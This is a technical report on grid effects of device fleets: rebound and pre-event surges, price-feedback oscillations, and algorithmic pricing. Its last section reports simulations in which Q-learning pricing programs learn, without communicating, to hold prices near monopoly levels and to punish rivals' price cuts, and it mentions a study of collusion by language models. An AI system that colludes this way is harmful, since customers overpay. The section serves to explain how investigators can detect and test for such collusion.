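The order in which the pumps came back on depended on how long each house could go without heat. Software had estimated how long each pump normally stays off between runs, using smart-meter readings and outdoor temperatures. It multiplied that time by a factor for how much further the owner would let the house cool, to get the longest time the pump could stay off. Each pump came back on when that time ran out, or 45 minutes after the event ended if that was sooner.

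In their forecasts, Müller and Jansen allowed pumps to stay off for three times their normal rest. A pump that usually rests for 20 minutes could therefore stay off for an hour, so it would return as soon as a one-hour event ended. A pump that rests for 25 minutes would return 15 minutes after the event. One that rests for 40 minutes could stay off for two hours, but the 45-minute limit would bring it back sooner.

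Müller and Jansen attribute the result to differences between the houses, which spread the release times widely. The rule would do nothing for identical houses, because their permitted times would all run out together. A random delay, which British law requires in home car chargers, would work even for identical houses. The comparison also rests on only one run of each kind, so the halving is encouraging but not a dependable average.

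A 45-minute release would not suit every fleet. In the example with 1,000 air conditioners, each house needs 43 minutes to recover. If the operator released them evenly over 45 minutes, almost none would have finished before the last ones started, and the peak would still come close to 5.6 MW. The operator could lower the peak to 4.0 MW by releasing 500 houses at the end of the event and the other 500 after the first group had recovered. The houses catching up would then draw 2.8 MW and those back to normal 1.2 MW, but the second group would wait an extra 43 minutes and warm by about 1 °C. The operator has to spread the release over a period that is long compared with the recovery time, and the comfort of the last houses limits how long that can be.

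The Bornholm tests also show how uncertain a rebound forecast can be. In a test with 141 houses, the researchers predicted a reduction of 177.5 kW and a rebound of 105.6 kW. The measured reduction was smaller, at 159.1 kW, and the rebound was larger, at 128.1 kW. Across all their experiments, the median error was 6.7% for the reduction and 22.9% for the peak of the rebound, and a quarter of the rebound forecasts missed by more than 40%. The rebound is harder to predict because it depends on how many pumps happen to restart together. On average, about 12% of the pumps did not respond to a command.

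The model also predicted the largest rebounds in mild weather, between 11 and 16 °C for events longer than an hour. It predicted almost no rebound in severe cold, because the pumps would have been running nearly all the time anyway. Tests run only on the coldest days could therefore underestimate the surge after an event in spring.

### What happens after events in real homes

*Take the Load Off* (Bailey, Brown and colleagues, 2025) reports a large Canadian trial that measured the rebound in each household. The trial was run with an electricity company that offered households rewards for using less electricity during three-hour events. In 177 homes, the company itself turned down electric heaters, switched off water heaters or delayed car charging, unless the household opted out. Each home had its own random schedule of events over 17 months, which makes the comparison between event and non-event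 hours unusually reliable.

The automated homes cut their use by 26.3% during events, then used about 23% more than they otherwise would have over the next two hours. Households that had to act themselves, with or without remote controls, cut their use by about 5% and showed no significant increase afterwards. Automation made the reduction about five times larger but also produced the rebound.

The 23% increase is for an average home. The trial could not produce a joint peak because the homes' events fell at different times, but if a company called an event for every home at once, the increases would coincide. A two-hour average, like a half-hourly meter reading, can also miss a short spike. Bailey and colleagues reported that the company could stagger the start or end of its events, or turn devices down only partly, but the trial did not test either option.

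Air conditioners in California also used extra electricity after events. Liddell, Austin and Chakraborty evaluated a programme run by Sacramento's public electricity company in *Smart Thermostat DR Gets a Makeover*. The programme had about 28,000 homes under automatic control in 2025. Its thermostats cooled houses before an event and cooled them again afterwards, and both raised demand. A smaller group of customers, who also paid a much higher price during events, had a larger rebound than the others in 2023 and 2024, but a similar or smaller one in 2025. The evaluators found no simple explanation for the change.

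The company also tried staggering homes' start times within an event to keep the reduction steady from hour to hour. The usual method, starting all homes together, gave a large reduction that soon faded, as the heat equation predicts. In the four-hour events of 2024, homes that started together cut 1.32 kW each in the best hour and 0.34 kW in the worst. Homes with staggered starts cut 0.66 kW in the best hour and 0.48 kW in the worst. But staggering also lowered the average reduction from 0.70 to 0.54 kW per home, so a programme that uses it needs about 30% more homes to deliver the same average.

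The evidence from Atlanta is more mixed. Researchers at the US Oak Ridge National Laboratory grouped one neighbourhood's devices by usage pattern to look for synchronization and rebound. *Synchronization and Rebound Effects in Residential Loads* (2024) reports both effects in the water heaters, especially those with high usage, but neither in the heating and cooling systems. A companion study, *The Empirical Effect of Fleet Optimization on Synchronization and Rebound Effects*, also found that the loads of 42 Atlanta water heaters converged when software optimized them.

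The equipment may explain part of the difference. *Using Synchronization as an Indicator of Controllability* (Tsybina, Lebakula and colleagues) describes what is probably the same neighbourhood, with 46 townhouses that had identical water heaters controlled by software that responded to a price signal. Identical tanks given the same prices are likely to heat at the same hours. Home heating and cooling also depend on each household's preferred temperature and on how much sun the house gets, which may have kept those systems from all running at the same time.

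The Atlanta finding means that a planner should measure each type of device separately, because a figure for the whole house can hide a strong rebound in one appliance. It doesn't establish that air conditioners have no rebound, since it comes from a few dozen homes under one control scheme, and air conditioners did rebound in the much larger Sacramento programme.

Some residents add to the surge by choosing a lower thermostat setting after a warm afternoon. The heat equation doesn't include this effect because it is based on the thermostat returning to its old setting. In *Understanding patterns of thermostat overrides after demand response events*, Tomat, Vellei and colleagues (2022) studied summer events in homes with Ecobee thermostats and treated each such change as a further rebound. Residents make these changes at different times, so the changes are more likely to lengthen a peak than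 to raise it.

### Surges before an event

A fleet with advance notice of an event can create a peak before it, most commonly by pre-cooling. Suppose the 1,000 houses in the example must switch off their cooling from 5 to 6 pm, and their controllers first cool them to 19 °C. All the units must run continuously from about 3:43 pm, drawing 5.6 MW until the event begins. The houses are still below 20 °C at 6 pm, so there is no immediate rebound. The surge now comes before the event instead of after it, and lasts 77 minutes instead of 43.

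An earlier surge is useful if the grid has surplus solar power at that hour, but the benefit to the household is less certain. In *Beyond Automation*, Bourg, Godinez and colleagues tested automatic thermostats in 63 Californian homes between 2023 and 2025, using schedules designed to limit both pre-cooling and the rebound. In the summer of 2025, one group of homes cut their use by 0.77 kW on days with pre-cooling and 0.60 kW on days without it. A year earlier, the reduction was slightly smaller in the week with pre-cooling (1.20 kW) than in the week without it (1.26 kW).

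Pre-cooling also seemed to make people less comfortable. Slightly more people opted out on those days, and some told interviewers they noticed the heat more after the house had been cold. The sample is too small to be conclusive, but Bourg and colleagues advise utilities to be cautious about pre-cooling until there is better evidence for it. Skipping pre-cooling also avoids the early peak. In the Canadian trial, where the company did not heat homes in advance, electricity use in the two hours before an event did not change significantly.

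Tomat and colleagues found that some residents who were told about an event a day ahead changed their thermostats beforehand to soften its effect. An estimate of the early surge should therefore count households that receive a warning as well as devices with a pre-cooling schedule.

Batteries could cause a similar surge on a much larger scale. Britain's Capacity Market pays power stations, batteries and other providers to be available when electricity is short, and a Capacity Market Notice warns them that a shortage may be coming. A battery that is half empty when the notice arrives might be unable to meet its obligation, so its operator has a reason to charge it immediately, which adds demand just as supplies are tightening.

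An independent panel that checks the national grid operator's forecasts has raised this possibility more than once. The Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Panel of Technical Experts Report on the NESO Electricity Capacity Report 2026* (2026) warns that batteries charging in advance may cause "a fast descent into a stress event", though it does not cite a case in which this happened. The panel suggests that forecasts of peak demand during a shortage may need to include this charging explicitly.

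Such a forecast would have to include how full the batteries are and when they will charge. In an invented example, a notice arrives four hours before an expected shortage, when the grid has 700 MW to spare. Batteries with a combined power of 1 GW can each run for two hours when full, but they are only half full, so they need 1 GWh, ignoring losses. If they all start charging immediately at full power, they add 1 GW of demand for an hour, which exceeds the spare supply by 300 MW and brings the shortage forward by several hours. If they spread the charging evenly over the four hours, they add only 250 MW. If they were already full, they would add nothing.

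The size of the early surge therefore depends on how full the batteries are when the warning arrives and how quickly they respond, so it can't be estimated from their total capacity alone. A company that tells thousands of home batteries to fill up before an event needs to make the same calculation for each street as well as for the national grid.

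## Test whether price-following controllers settle or oscillate

Unlike a clock or a remote command, a real-time price changes in response to the controllers that follow it. If thousands of controllers cut their demand because the price is high, the price falls, and the lower price brings the demand back. Price and demand may then settle or keep oscillating, depending on how strongly the controllers react and how many react at once.

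### Loop gain

Suppose that the price of electricity, in dollars per MWh, rises with demand D in megawatts:

p = 20 + 0.05 D

Each extra megawatt of demand adds 5 cents to the price. Controllers read the latest price and reduce their demand by k MW for every dollar the price rises. Supply and demand balance at 1,000 MW and $70. Then a disturbance lifts demand to 1,200 MW for one round, which raises the price to $80.

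With k = 10, the controllers respond to the extra $10 by cutting demand to 900 MW, which is 100 MW below the balance point. The price drops to $65, which is $5 too low, so they raise demand to 1,050 MW. Each error is half the size of the one before and in the opposite direction. That ratio is the loop gain, G, which measures how strongly an error in demand causes an opposite error through its effect on the price. Here G = 0.05k, the slope of the supply price multiplied by the strength of the response. With k = 24, G is 1.2, so each error is 20% bigger than the one before.

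| Round | Demand, k = 10 (G = 0.5) | Price | Demand, k = 24 (G = 1.2) | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,200 MW | $80.00 | 1,200 MW | $80.00 |
| 1 | 900 MW | $65.00 | 760 MW | $58.00 |
| 2 | 1,050 MW | $72.50 | 1,288 MW | $84.40 |
| 3 | 975 MW | $68.75 | 654 MW | $52.72 |
| 4 | 1,013 MW | $70.63 | 1,415 MW | $90.74 |
| 5 | 994 MW | $69.69 | 502 MW | $45.12 |

Each round multiplies the deviation by −G, so it shrinks if G is below 1 and grows if G is above 1. In a real fleet, the deviation stops growing once every device is fully on or fully off, but the swings continue.

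Price-following helps most when a shortage lasts. If other users' demand rises by 200 MW and stays there, the price rises by $10 without any response. With G = 0.5, the price settles only $10/(1 + G), or $6.67, above its old level. When a disturbance is brief, the correction arrives after it has ended and becomes a new disturbance. If an independent disturbance arrives every round, the variance of the price is 1/(1 − G²) times what it would be without any response. The variance is a third higher at G = 0.5 and more than five times as high at G = 0.9, so a fleet can be stable and still make prices much more erratic.

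To test a real fleet, an operator needs both factors in the loop gain. Generators' offers give the slope of the supply price. To measure the demand response, the operator can vary the price sent to randomly chosen homes and record how their demand changes. The operator must then scale the result up to the planned fleet. If 1,000 homes cut 0.1 MW for each extra dollar, their loop gain in this market is 0.005, and a trial would look stable. With 240,000 such homes, k is 24 and the market is unstable.

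### Slower and staggered responses

A fleet with a high gain can still settle if only some of its controllers adjust in each round. Let a be the share that adjusts, chosen at random each time, while the rest keep their previous setting. If demand is d above the balance point, the controllers that keep their setting contribute (1 − a)d to the next deviation, and those that adjust contribute −aGd. The new deviation is therefore:

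[1 − a(1 + G)] d

The disturbance shrinks as long as the bracket lies between −1 and 1, which requires a, the share of controllers adjusting each round, to be below 2/(1 + G). With G = 1.2, that share must be below 91%. If half the controllers adjust each round, the bracket is −0.1, and the 200 MW disturbance falls to 20 MW and then to 2 MW. With G = 5, the disturbance shrinks only if fewer than a third adjust each round.

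The same formula applies if every device moves only a fraction a of the way towards its target level. A battery can do that, but an ordinary air conditioner is either on or off, so it needs the random version.

Too small a share makes the fleet slow to respond. If 1% of controllers adjust every five minutes and G is 1.2, a disturbance takes more than eight hours to shrink by 90%. Such a fleet is stable but does little about a shortage that lasts an hour. The best share in this simple model is 1/(1 + G), about 45% here, which removes the error in one round.

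Whether the fleet settles also depends on how the controllers take turns. If groups update in a fixed order, each keeps its old setting until its next turn, so part of the fleet is always acting on an old price. With n groups, the loop is stable only if G is below n. At G = 2.5, the fleet settles if a randomly chosen half updates each round, but not if two fixed halves alternate.

Old price data cause a similar problem. If the price reaches the controllers one round late, the condition for settling tightens to aG < 1. When the whole fleet responds at once, the threshold stays at G = 1 and the extra delay only slows the swings.

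### Volatility when buyers do not bid

The straight lines in this example are a simplification, but *Volatility of Power Grids under Real-Time Pricing* (Roozbehani, Dahleh and Mitter, 2011) derives a similar condition for curved supply and demand. In its model, a grid operator knows the generators' costs but not how buyers will react to a price. For each interval, the operator assumes that demand will stay at its latest level, finds the cheapest way to supply that amount, and announces the cost of the last unit as the next price. Buyers adjust their demand after seeing the price, rather than submitting bids beforehand.

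The condition compares two elasticities, the percentages by which demand and supply change when the price changes by 1%. In the example with k = 24, a 1% rise from $70 cuts demand by 1.68% and raises supply by 1.4%, so the ratio of demand elasticity to supply elasticity is 1.2, the same as the loop gain. Roozbehani and colleagues proved that if this ratio stays below 1 at every price, the price settles whatever its starting value. They also proved an upper bound on volatility proportional to 1/(1 − ratio), so increasing the ratio from 0.5 to 0.9 makes the bound five times as large.

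The bound is an upper limit, not a forecast. A market can also be stable even if the ratio exceeds 1 at some price. In one of the paper's examples, the ratio reaches 2 and the price still settles.

They also simulated a day of five-minute prices in a market with an average demand of about 4 GW. In one run, where fixed demand shrank to 7.5% of its original level and price-responsive demand made up the rest, volatility was 51 times as high as without real-time pricing. In another, which kept 70% of the fixed demand and used a gentler cost curve, volatility was 2.3 times as high. A small responsive share is therefore unlikely to destabilize a market, which fits the rule that the gain grows with the fleet.

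Forecasting demand from the average of several past intervals, instead of from one, could settle a market that was already near its balance point for ratios up to about 3. But once the ratio exceeded about 1.05, averaging could not settle the market from every starting price. The condition for staggered response may also hold only near the balance point when supply and demand are curved, since a large disturbance can push prices to where the gain is higher.

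Several assumptions limit the result. The model assumes that lines are never congested, generators have unlimited capacity and enough reserve is always available at the ordinary cost. Its demand depends only on the current price, whereas a battery's demand also depends on how full it is, and an air conditioner's on how warm the house is. The model also assumes that supply never changes unexpectedly. Roozbehani and colleagues acknowledge that more responsive demand may be worth having when generation is volatile.

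### Air conditioners in a five-minute market

Stored heat and cold can produce swings even when buyers do bid. In *Load Synchronization and Sustained Oscillations Induced by Transactive Control*, Nazir and Hiskens (2017) simulated 1,000 air conditioners in a local market that set a price every five minutes. Each thermostat bid between $10 and $50 per MWh, bidding more as its room warmed, and units that bid at least the market price could run. The feeder could carry 70% of what all the units could draw together. If the units willing to pay the base price would exceed that limit, the market raised the price until the load fitted.

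1. For six hours the base price was $42. Few bids were high enough, so the houses warmed up, and after about three hours their temperatures had converged.
2. The base price then fell to $20. Most units now wanted to run, and demand reached the feeder limit. The market price rose above $20 and rationed the power. Demand stayed flat, and the rooms settled near their set-points.
3. After another six hours the base price fell to $9. Demand began to swing widely and hit the feeder limit again and again.

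In the second stage, the $20 price still separated houses that needed cooling from those that could wait. In the third, the base price was $9 and the lowest bid was $10, so every thermostat bid above the price, however cool its room. The units then went back to their ordinary thermostat cycles. Because the rooms' temperatures were already close together, the units cycled in step, as in the simulation by Sinitsyn and colleagues, but here a price set off the swings instead of a remote command.

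Giving the homes different set-points had little effect. Bids depend on how far a house is from its set-point, and a house set to 20 °C and one set to 23 °C can both be half a degree too warm. When Nazir and Hiskens instead moved the base price between $20 and $30, demand also fluctuated sharply, because many bids were close together and a small change took the price past all of them.

In a follow-up, Nazir and Hiskens (2018), in *A Dynamical Systems Approach to Modeling and Analysis of Transactive Energy Coordination*, reduced the behaviour of identical devices to one multiplier:

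α = a − γβK

Here a is the share of stored energy (or coolness) that a device keeps from one round to the next, not the share of controllers that adjust. γ is how much a round of running adds, β is how steeply the bid falls as the store fills, and K is how strongly a bid affects the chance of running. The load settles if α is between −1 and 1. The first example has a = 0.9, γ = 0.1, β = 50 and K = 0.02, which gives α = 0.8 and a smooth approach to balance. The second example, which describes leaky houses with oversized air conditioners and aggressive bids, has a = 0.7, γ = 0.25, β = 150 and K = 0.05, which gives α = −1.175 and growing swings.

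The multiplier leaves out the feeder limit and the thermostat's enforced rest, the two features that caused the swings at $9. A fleet can pass this test and still oscillate, so testing it also requires a simulation with realistic thermostats in which the houses start out synchronized.

Nazir and Hiskens then designed a controller that plans prices up to three hours ahead and limits the share of air conditioners in any narrow band of bids. In a simulated network of 1,473 customers, about 40% of the air conditioners were in one band when there was no limit. A 25% limit kept peak demand at 5.2 MW, the same as with no limit. Spreading the devices more widely with a 15% limit raised it to 6.8 MW.

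### A forecast that everyone trusts

Controllers that forecast the price, instead of reacting to the last one, have a different problem because acting on a shared forecast can make it wrong. The economist W. Brian Arthur described this problem in 1994 using El Farol, a bar in Santa Fe. A hundred people decide separately whether to go, and the evening is enjoyable only if no more than 60 turn up. If they all trust a forecast that 30 people will come, all 100 go, and if they all trust a forecast of 90, nobody does. Arthur simulated people who each had several forecasting rules and used whichever had worked best lately. Attendance averaged about 60 but never settled there.

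In the minority game, which the physicists Damien Challet and Yi-Cheng Zhang introduced in 1997, an odd number of players each choose one of two sides, and those on the smaller side win. Batteries choosing between two cheap hours are in nearly the same position. In simulations, players with a wide enough variety of strategies can divide more evenly than they would by tossing coins. When there are too many players for the variety of strategies, they crowd onto the same side and do worse than they would by tossing coins.

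A mixed strategy, in which each controller chooses at random with fixed probabilities, prevents that crowding. Suppose 1,000 chargers share equipment that can serve 600 at once. If each starts with a probability of 57%, the average number running is 570 and the standard deviation is about 16. The fleet exceeds the limit in roughly one round in 40, and randomness can't reduce that to zero. The method also needs a good estimate of how many chargers there are, and a separate random draw for each one, because devices that share a random seed would all start together.

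Owners must also be willing to keep to the probabilities. Hirth (2026), in *The overlooked price feedback*, describes this problem for home batteries on real-time prices. A large fleet of identical batteries tends to make all the hours in which it charges equally expensive. No owner then has a reason to prefer any of those hours, so nothing keeps the fleet's charging divided in the way that made the prices equal. If one hour becomes slightly cheaper, every battery shifts its charging to it. Once retailers expect that shift, the hour becomes the most expensive, and the batteries shift back. Batteries that differ, or whose wear costs rise with use, don't have this problem, because each has one best response to a given set of prices.

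Controllers can learn a workable division between the hours without anyone calculating probabilities. If they shift gradually away from hours that turned out badly, some will come to favour the early hour and others the late one. Learning slowly has the same effect as a small *a* in the damping formula. If all the controllers switch after each bad night, they will only move the crowding from one hour to another, and identical software learning from identical data could easily do that. Even a fleet that has found a good division needs a new one when the weather, the tariffs or the number of devices changes.

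### The case for real-time pricing

Buyers can avoid much of this instability by bidding before the market sets the price. In the example with k = 24, demand follows the line D = 2,680 − 24p. An operator that knows this line can solve it together with the supply equation and announce $70 immediately. The gain is still 1.2, but it doesn't cause oscillation because no buyer reacts to an out-of-date price.

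A field trial on the Olympic Peninsula in Washington State, with a few homes in Oregon, used this method from early 2006 to March 2007. *Pacific Northwest GridWise Testbed Demonstration Projects* (Hammerstrom, Ambrosio and colleagues, 2007) reports that the trial divided 112 homes among fixed prices, time-of-use prices, real-time prices and a control group. Water pumps and back-up generators also took part. The market collected bids and set a price every five minutes, more than 100,000 times. It kept the power imported through the feeder below an imposed limit in all but one interval. The researchers estimated that it cut peak load by 5% when the limit was 750 kW and by about 20% when it was 500 kW.

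Two design choices probably helped. Each thermostat based its bid on how far the room was from its set-point and on the average and spread of prices over the previous 24 hours, so a single odd price had little effect on later bids. The water heaters, which did not bid, switched off at random with a probability that rose with the price, so a price rise switched off only some of them. If the average price was $75 with a standard deviation of $25, a heater on a middle setting had a 34% chance of switching off at $100 and a 50% chance at $150.

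Chassin and Kiesling (2008), in *Decentralized Coordination through Digital Technology, Dynamic Pricing, and Customer-Driven Control*, used the trial to argue that this kind of coordination can match or outperform central control. The trial shows that a five-minute market with household bids can run for a year, but it is weaker evidence about a large fleet. The project controlled only about 75 kW of household load, simulated most of the generators in its market, and treated equipment in different places as if it were on one feeder. Its base price came from the previous day's wholesale prices, which so few homes could not affect. When demand was below the feeder limit, the supply price was flat and the loop gain was zero.

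In many wholesale markets, retailers, not households, bid for power, usually a day ahead. A retailer that ignores its customers' batteries buys too little power for the cheap hours and pays for the shortfall later, so it has a reason to include their response in its bids. Hirth found that 18 simulation studies of home batteries all left this effect out, and almost all predicted new local peaks.

Hirth simulated 100 German homes on one transformer, half of them with a battery. When prices did not account for the batteries, peak imports (the average of the highest 1% of hours) rose by 83%. When charging raised the price and discharging lowered it, peak imports fell by 6%, and the number of hours in which all the batteries charged or discharged together at full power fell from 169 a year to 7. With electric cars in half the homes, the peak rose by 324% when prices did not account for charging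 and by 24% when they did. A fixed tariff does not correct for this during the night, because its price stays low however many cars start charging.

However, the simulation calculates the balanced outcome directly, assuming that retailers correctly predict how the batteries will respond. It therefore shows where the loop would settle but doesn't test whether it would get there.

The wholesale price also can't protect a street where batteries are unusually common. Hirth gives the formula √(rE) for the national charging peak on the most critical night, where E is the energy the batteries take in and r is how quickly national demand, net of wind and solar power, falls and rises around its lowest point. With E = 76 GWh and r = 3.9 GW per hour, the peak is 17 GW, an average of 91 kW for each of 190,000 local networks. Other night-time load adds 68 kW, for a total of 159 kW, which is below the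 old evening peak of 169 kW.

If only half of those networks have batteries, the national fleet is half the size and moves the price less, so it charges over fewer hours. Its peak falls to about 12 GW, but this is spread over 95,000 networks, or 128 kW each. With the other load, each network's total is 196 kW, 16% above the old peak.

### Batteries that follow minute-by-minute prices

The feedback loop between prices and controllers is tighter in balancing markets, where grid operators correct the remaining mismatch between supply and demand in real time. Belgium's operator publishes a new price every minute, with a delay of about two minutes, and rewards companies for departing from their schedules when that helps the grid. Companies don't bid their batteries' response in advance, so this market is closer to the model of Roozbehani and colleagues than a day-ahead auction is.

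In *Herd Behavior in Decentralized Balancing Models*, Bruninx, Decuyper and colleagues (2026) added batteries to a simulation of this market based on data from 2023. Each battery discharged at full power when the price rose above one threshold and charged at full power when it fell below another. With 200 MW of batteries, the operator's balancing costs fell by about 12.5%. With more batteries the savings shrank, and from 450 MW the costs were higher than with no batteries, because the batteries overshot and the operator had to pay for reserves to correct them. The owners still made a profit at that point, so they had no financial reason to stop.

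A tester who checks only 15-minute averages could easily miss these swings. In the simulation, the one-minute imbalance clearly changed as the fleet grew, but the 15-minute average hardly did, because the ups and downs cancelled within each quarter-hour, the period the market uses to settle payments. A price formula that produced fewer extreme values gave the lowest costs at 300 MW and above, probably because it pushed fewer batteries past their thresholds. The exact turning points depend on the assumption that no battery allows for its own effect on the price, and real traders may be more careful.

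Similar behaviour has appeared in the Netherlands. *aFRR Bidding Strategies for Home Battery Aggregators*, a study from Delft University of Technology, reports that companies controlling home batteries adopted this price-following strategy suddenly and at the same time, and that system oscillations followed. Wampack's *aFRR pays better than passive imbalance. Here's how you can get started* cites figures from the grid operator TenneT, in which the national imbalance changed sign in 17% of quarter-hours in 2024 and 27% in 2025. TenneT attributed the rise to fast solar, wind and battery equipment responding to the same price, and to closer links with a European platform for sharing reserves. The figures don't separate these two causes, so we can't tell from them how much of the rise came from batteries.

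TenneT tried publishing its data five minutes late instead of two. Spectral, an energy software company, found that the sign changed just as often with the longer delay, and TenneT went back to the shorter one. The linear model gives no reason to expect a longer delay to help, because the delay doesn't change the strength of the response. TenneT has since begun adjusting the software that dispatches its reserves. Sweden is considering whether to publish balancing prices closer to real time. Energiforsk's *Study on publication of price information for balancing markets* (2026) weighs the lower costs and extra flexibility this could bring against the risk of overreaction.

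## Check whether pricing algorithms keep prices high

When sellers' programs hold a price above the competitive level, the problem is harder to notice than an overloaded transformer, which trips, or an unstable price, which swings visibly on a chart. Customers pay a little more on each sale, but nothing breaks, every sale goes through, and the price may even be steadier than usual.

Suppose two shops sell similar gadgets for $1.78 each, and each gadget costs them $1. If competition would bring the price down to $1.47, customers are paying 21% too much. Receipts and price histories don't show the overcharge because they record only actual prices, and higher rents or wages could also explain the $1.78. An investigator has to estimate the competitive price, then find out what keeps the actual price above it.

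### Agreements, shared software and separate learning

Sellers can agree on a price and use software to set it. In 2015 the US government prosecuted an online poster seller who had done this with rivals on Amazon. The agreement itself is the offence, and messages between the sellers can prove it.

Competitors can also rely on the same company for pricing. The company's software can combine private data from all of them and recommend prices that move together, so they don't need to contact one another. Investigators can examine the contracts, the data each client supplies and how the software uses it.

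Tacit collusion involves no agreement. Each seller runs its own program, which has data only on that seller's sales and its rivals' posted prices. There are no messages or pooled data to find, so the evidence has to come from how the programs behave. Economists have studied this mostly in simulations, where they can stop a market at any moment, change one price and watch what happens.

### How a pricing program learns

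The best-known simulation is in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020). It uses Q-learning, a simple method of learning by trial and error. A Q-learning program keeps a table with a row for every situation and a column for every action. Each cell holds an estimate of the total future profit from taking that action in that situation.

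In the main version of the game, two sellers each choose among 15 prices. The situation is the pair of prices from the previous period, so the table has 15 × 15 = 225 rows, 15 columns and 3,375 cells. In each period:

1. The program finds the row for last period's two prices.
2. It picks the price with the highest estimate in that row, or sometimes a price at random. Almost all its early choices are random, and the random share then fades towards zero.
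3. Both programs post their prices at the same moment, customers buy, and each program records its profit.
4. The program revises the one cell it has just used.

The revision follows this rule:

New estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit + δ × best estimate in the next row)

The learning rate α sets how far one experience moves the estimate, and the discount factor δ sets how much next period's profit counts today. If α = 0.15, δ = 0.95, the old estimate is 6.00, the profit is 0.30 and the best estimate in the next row is 6.20, then the new estimate is 0.85 × 6.00 + 0.15 × (0.30 + 0.95 × 6.20), or about 6.03.

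The last term lets a program learn from the later effects of a price. If a price cut earns a good profit today but leads to a row where every estimate is low, the program lowers its estimate for that cut.

Nobody gave the programs information about demand or each other, or told them to cooperate. Calvano and colleagues ran each experiment 1,000 times and stopped a run once neither program's strategy had changed for 100,000 periods.

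### The profit index

In this market each unit costs 1 to supply. Customers choose between two similar products or buy neither, so a cheaper seller gains customers without winning all of them. If each seller sets its most profitable price given the other's price, each charges about 1.47 and earns about 0.223 per period. A monopolist owning both products would charge about 1.92 and earn about 0.337 on each. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) reused the same market with quantities a hundred times larger, and reports the two profits as 22.29 and 33.75.

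Calvano and colleagues measure collusion by how far profit has moved from the competitive level to the monopoly level:

Index = (profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

A seller that earns 0.31 has an index of (0.31 − 0.223)/(0.337 − 0.223), or about 0.76. Competition gives 0 and monopoly gives 1.

Across 10,000 combinations of learning rate and exploration, the average index ranged from 0.70 to 0.90. In the combination studied most closely, it was 0.85 with two sellers, 0.64 with three and 0.56 with four. This decline seems slower than the decline among people. In early laboratory experiments, people often colluded in pairs, rarely in threes and almost never in larger groups, although later experiments found more cooperation.

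A small positive index is weak evidence that the programs kept prices high, because the 15 permitted prices did not include the exact competitive price. Two programs that each set the nearest permitted price above it would score about 0.12.

The index can also understate the harm to customers, because sellers lose profit if they charge more than the monopoly price. If both sellers in this market charged 2.30, each would earn about 0.244 and the index would be only 0.19, even though customers would be paying far more than a monopolist would charge. Investigators should therefore report the price alongside the index.

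Outside a simulation, an investigator has to estimate both benchmarks. If the investigator estimates competitive profit at 0.223 but the true figure is 0.26, the seller earning 0.31 gets an index of 0.76 when it should be 0.65. The same error changes the index more when the seller's profit is closer to the competitive level.

### Force a price cut and watch the response

High profits don't show why sellers avoid undercutting each other. Economists usually reserve the word collusion for prices sustained by reward and punishment, where each seller keeps its price high because a cut would provoke a costly response. To test for this, Calvano and colleagues waited until two pricing programs had settled, forced one to cut its price for a single period, then let it choose its own prices again and tracked both programs' prices.

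Take a pair that has settled at 1.78. The demand formula gives each seller a profit of 0.323 per period.

- The forced seller cuts to about 1.60, the most profitable price while its rival stays at 1.78. Its profit rises to 0.355, a gain of 0.032.
- In the next period the rival drops to about 1.54, and the seller that made the cut prices just above that. With both near 1.54, each earns about 0.250, which is 0.073 less than before.
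- Prices then climb back, in most cases within five to seven periods.

In the first period of punishment alone, the seller forced to cut its price lost more than twice what it had gained from the cut. The cut left it worse off overall in more than 95% of cases, and its discounted profits fell by 3–4% on average.

After a small forced price cut, both programs set even lower prices in the next period. Programs that were only drifting back to their resting prices would not do that, so this is good evidence of punishment.

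Two control experiments support this. When the programs put little weight on the future (δ = 0.35), the index fell to 0.16. When they had no memory of past prices, and so could not respond to a cut, the index was only slightly above what rounding would produce. Contrary to this pattern, lowering δ even further raised the index a little. Calvano and colleagues think this happened because δ also affects how fast the estimates change.

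In about half the runs, each program's strategy was the best possible response to the other's, and in the rest it was usually close. The programs very rarely had the best response for every possible situation, including those that no longer arose once prices had settled. But even across all situations, their choices cost them less than 2% of the achievable profit on average.

Learning was also slow. With mid-range settings, a run took an average of 850,000 periods to settle, or about eight years at one price every five minutes. Profits began to rise much earlier. When Calvano and colleagues paired programs that had learned with different partners, the index dropped from 0.85 to about 0.20, then recovered most of the way in less than a tenth of the original time. A firm that trained a program in a simulator might therefore still have to wait for it to adapt to its real rivals.

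### Poor learning can produce the same price

A program can also charge too much because it never learned that charging less would be more profitable. Suppose it tries a price cut twice, early on, while its rival is choosing prices at random. Both times the rival happens to charge even less, so the program records a low estimate of the profit from cutting. If its random trials then stop, it may never cut again, even though a cut would now be profitable and the rival would not retaliate.

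In *Artificial Intelligence: Can Seemingly Collusive Outcomes Be Avoided?*, Abada and Lambin (2023) simulated a few agents that traded electricity stored in batteries. Using only past market prices and their own payoffs, the agents quickly reached decisions that looked collusive, without communicating. Abada and Lambin showed that this could come from imperfect exploration instead of sophisticated strategy.

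Collusion between batteries means trading less electricity than they would if they competed. In an invented market, batteries earn the gap between the night and evening prices, which shrinks as they trade more: gap = 60 − 0.1 × total MWh. If two owners each choose the best quantity given the other's, both trade 200 MWh, the gap is $20 per MWh and each earns $4,000. If each trades only 150 MWh, the gap widens to $30 per MWh and each earns $4,500. Evening electricity then costs more than it needs to, and the only sign is that the batteries are used less than they could be.

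This problem differs from the swings that price-following batteries cause, because the batteries here leave the price gap wide and steady. A few large owners are also enough to cause it. One household's battery is too small to move the price, but a company that trades for 100,000 of them can. In *Algorithms in Power Markets*, Abada and Lambin expected algorithms to take over many decisions about energy use, which would give such companies more to trade.

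The economists Arnoud den Boer, Janusz Meylahn and Maarten Pieter Schinkel examined how the Q-learning program works in *Artificial Collusion* (2022) and saw no immediate reason for alarm. Critics argue that a firm would not adopt a program that needs such long and costly training, and that a cleverer rival could exploit it. Calvano and colleagues found little room for exploitation once the programs had finished learning, but left open what could happen before then.

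Other explanations for high prices don't require punishment or a shortage of trials. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (2026) describes one, proposed by Banchio and Mantegazza, in which programs that learn side by side make correlated errors in their estimates, and these errors are enough to keep prices high.

In a later paper, Calvano and colleagues replied by separating genuine from spurious collusion. According to *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, they call the results of their 2020 method genuine because the programs responded to forced price cuts and became less collusive when future profits counted for less. They call high prices spurious when the cause is setting every initial estimate in the table too high. In the 2020 paper, they had tried that kind of start with random exploration switched off and found almost perfect collusion, so the highest collusion index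 can come from a test that gives the weakest evidence of genuine collusion.

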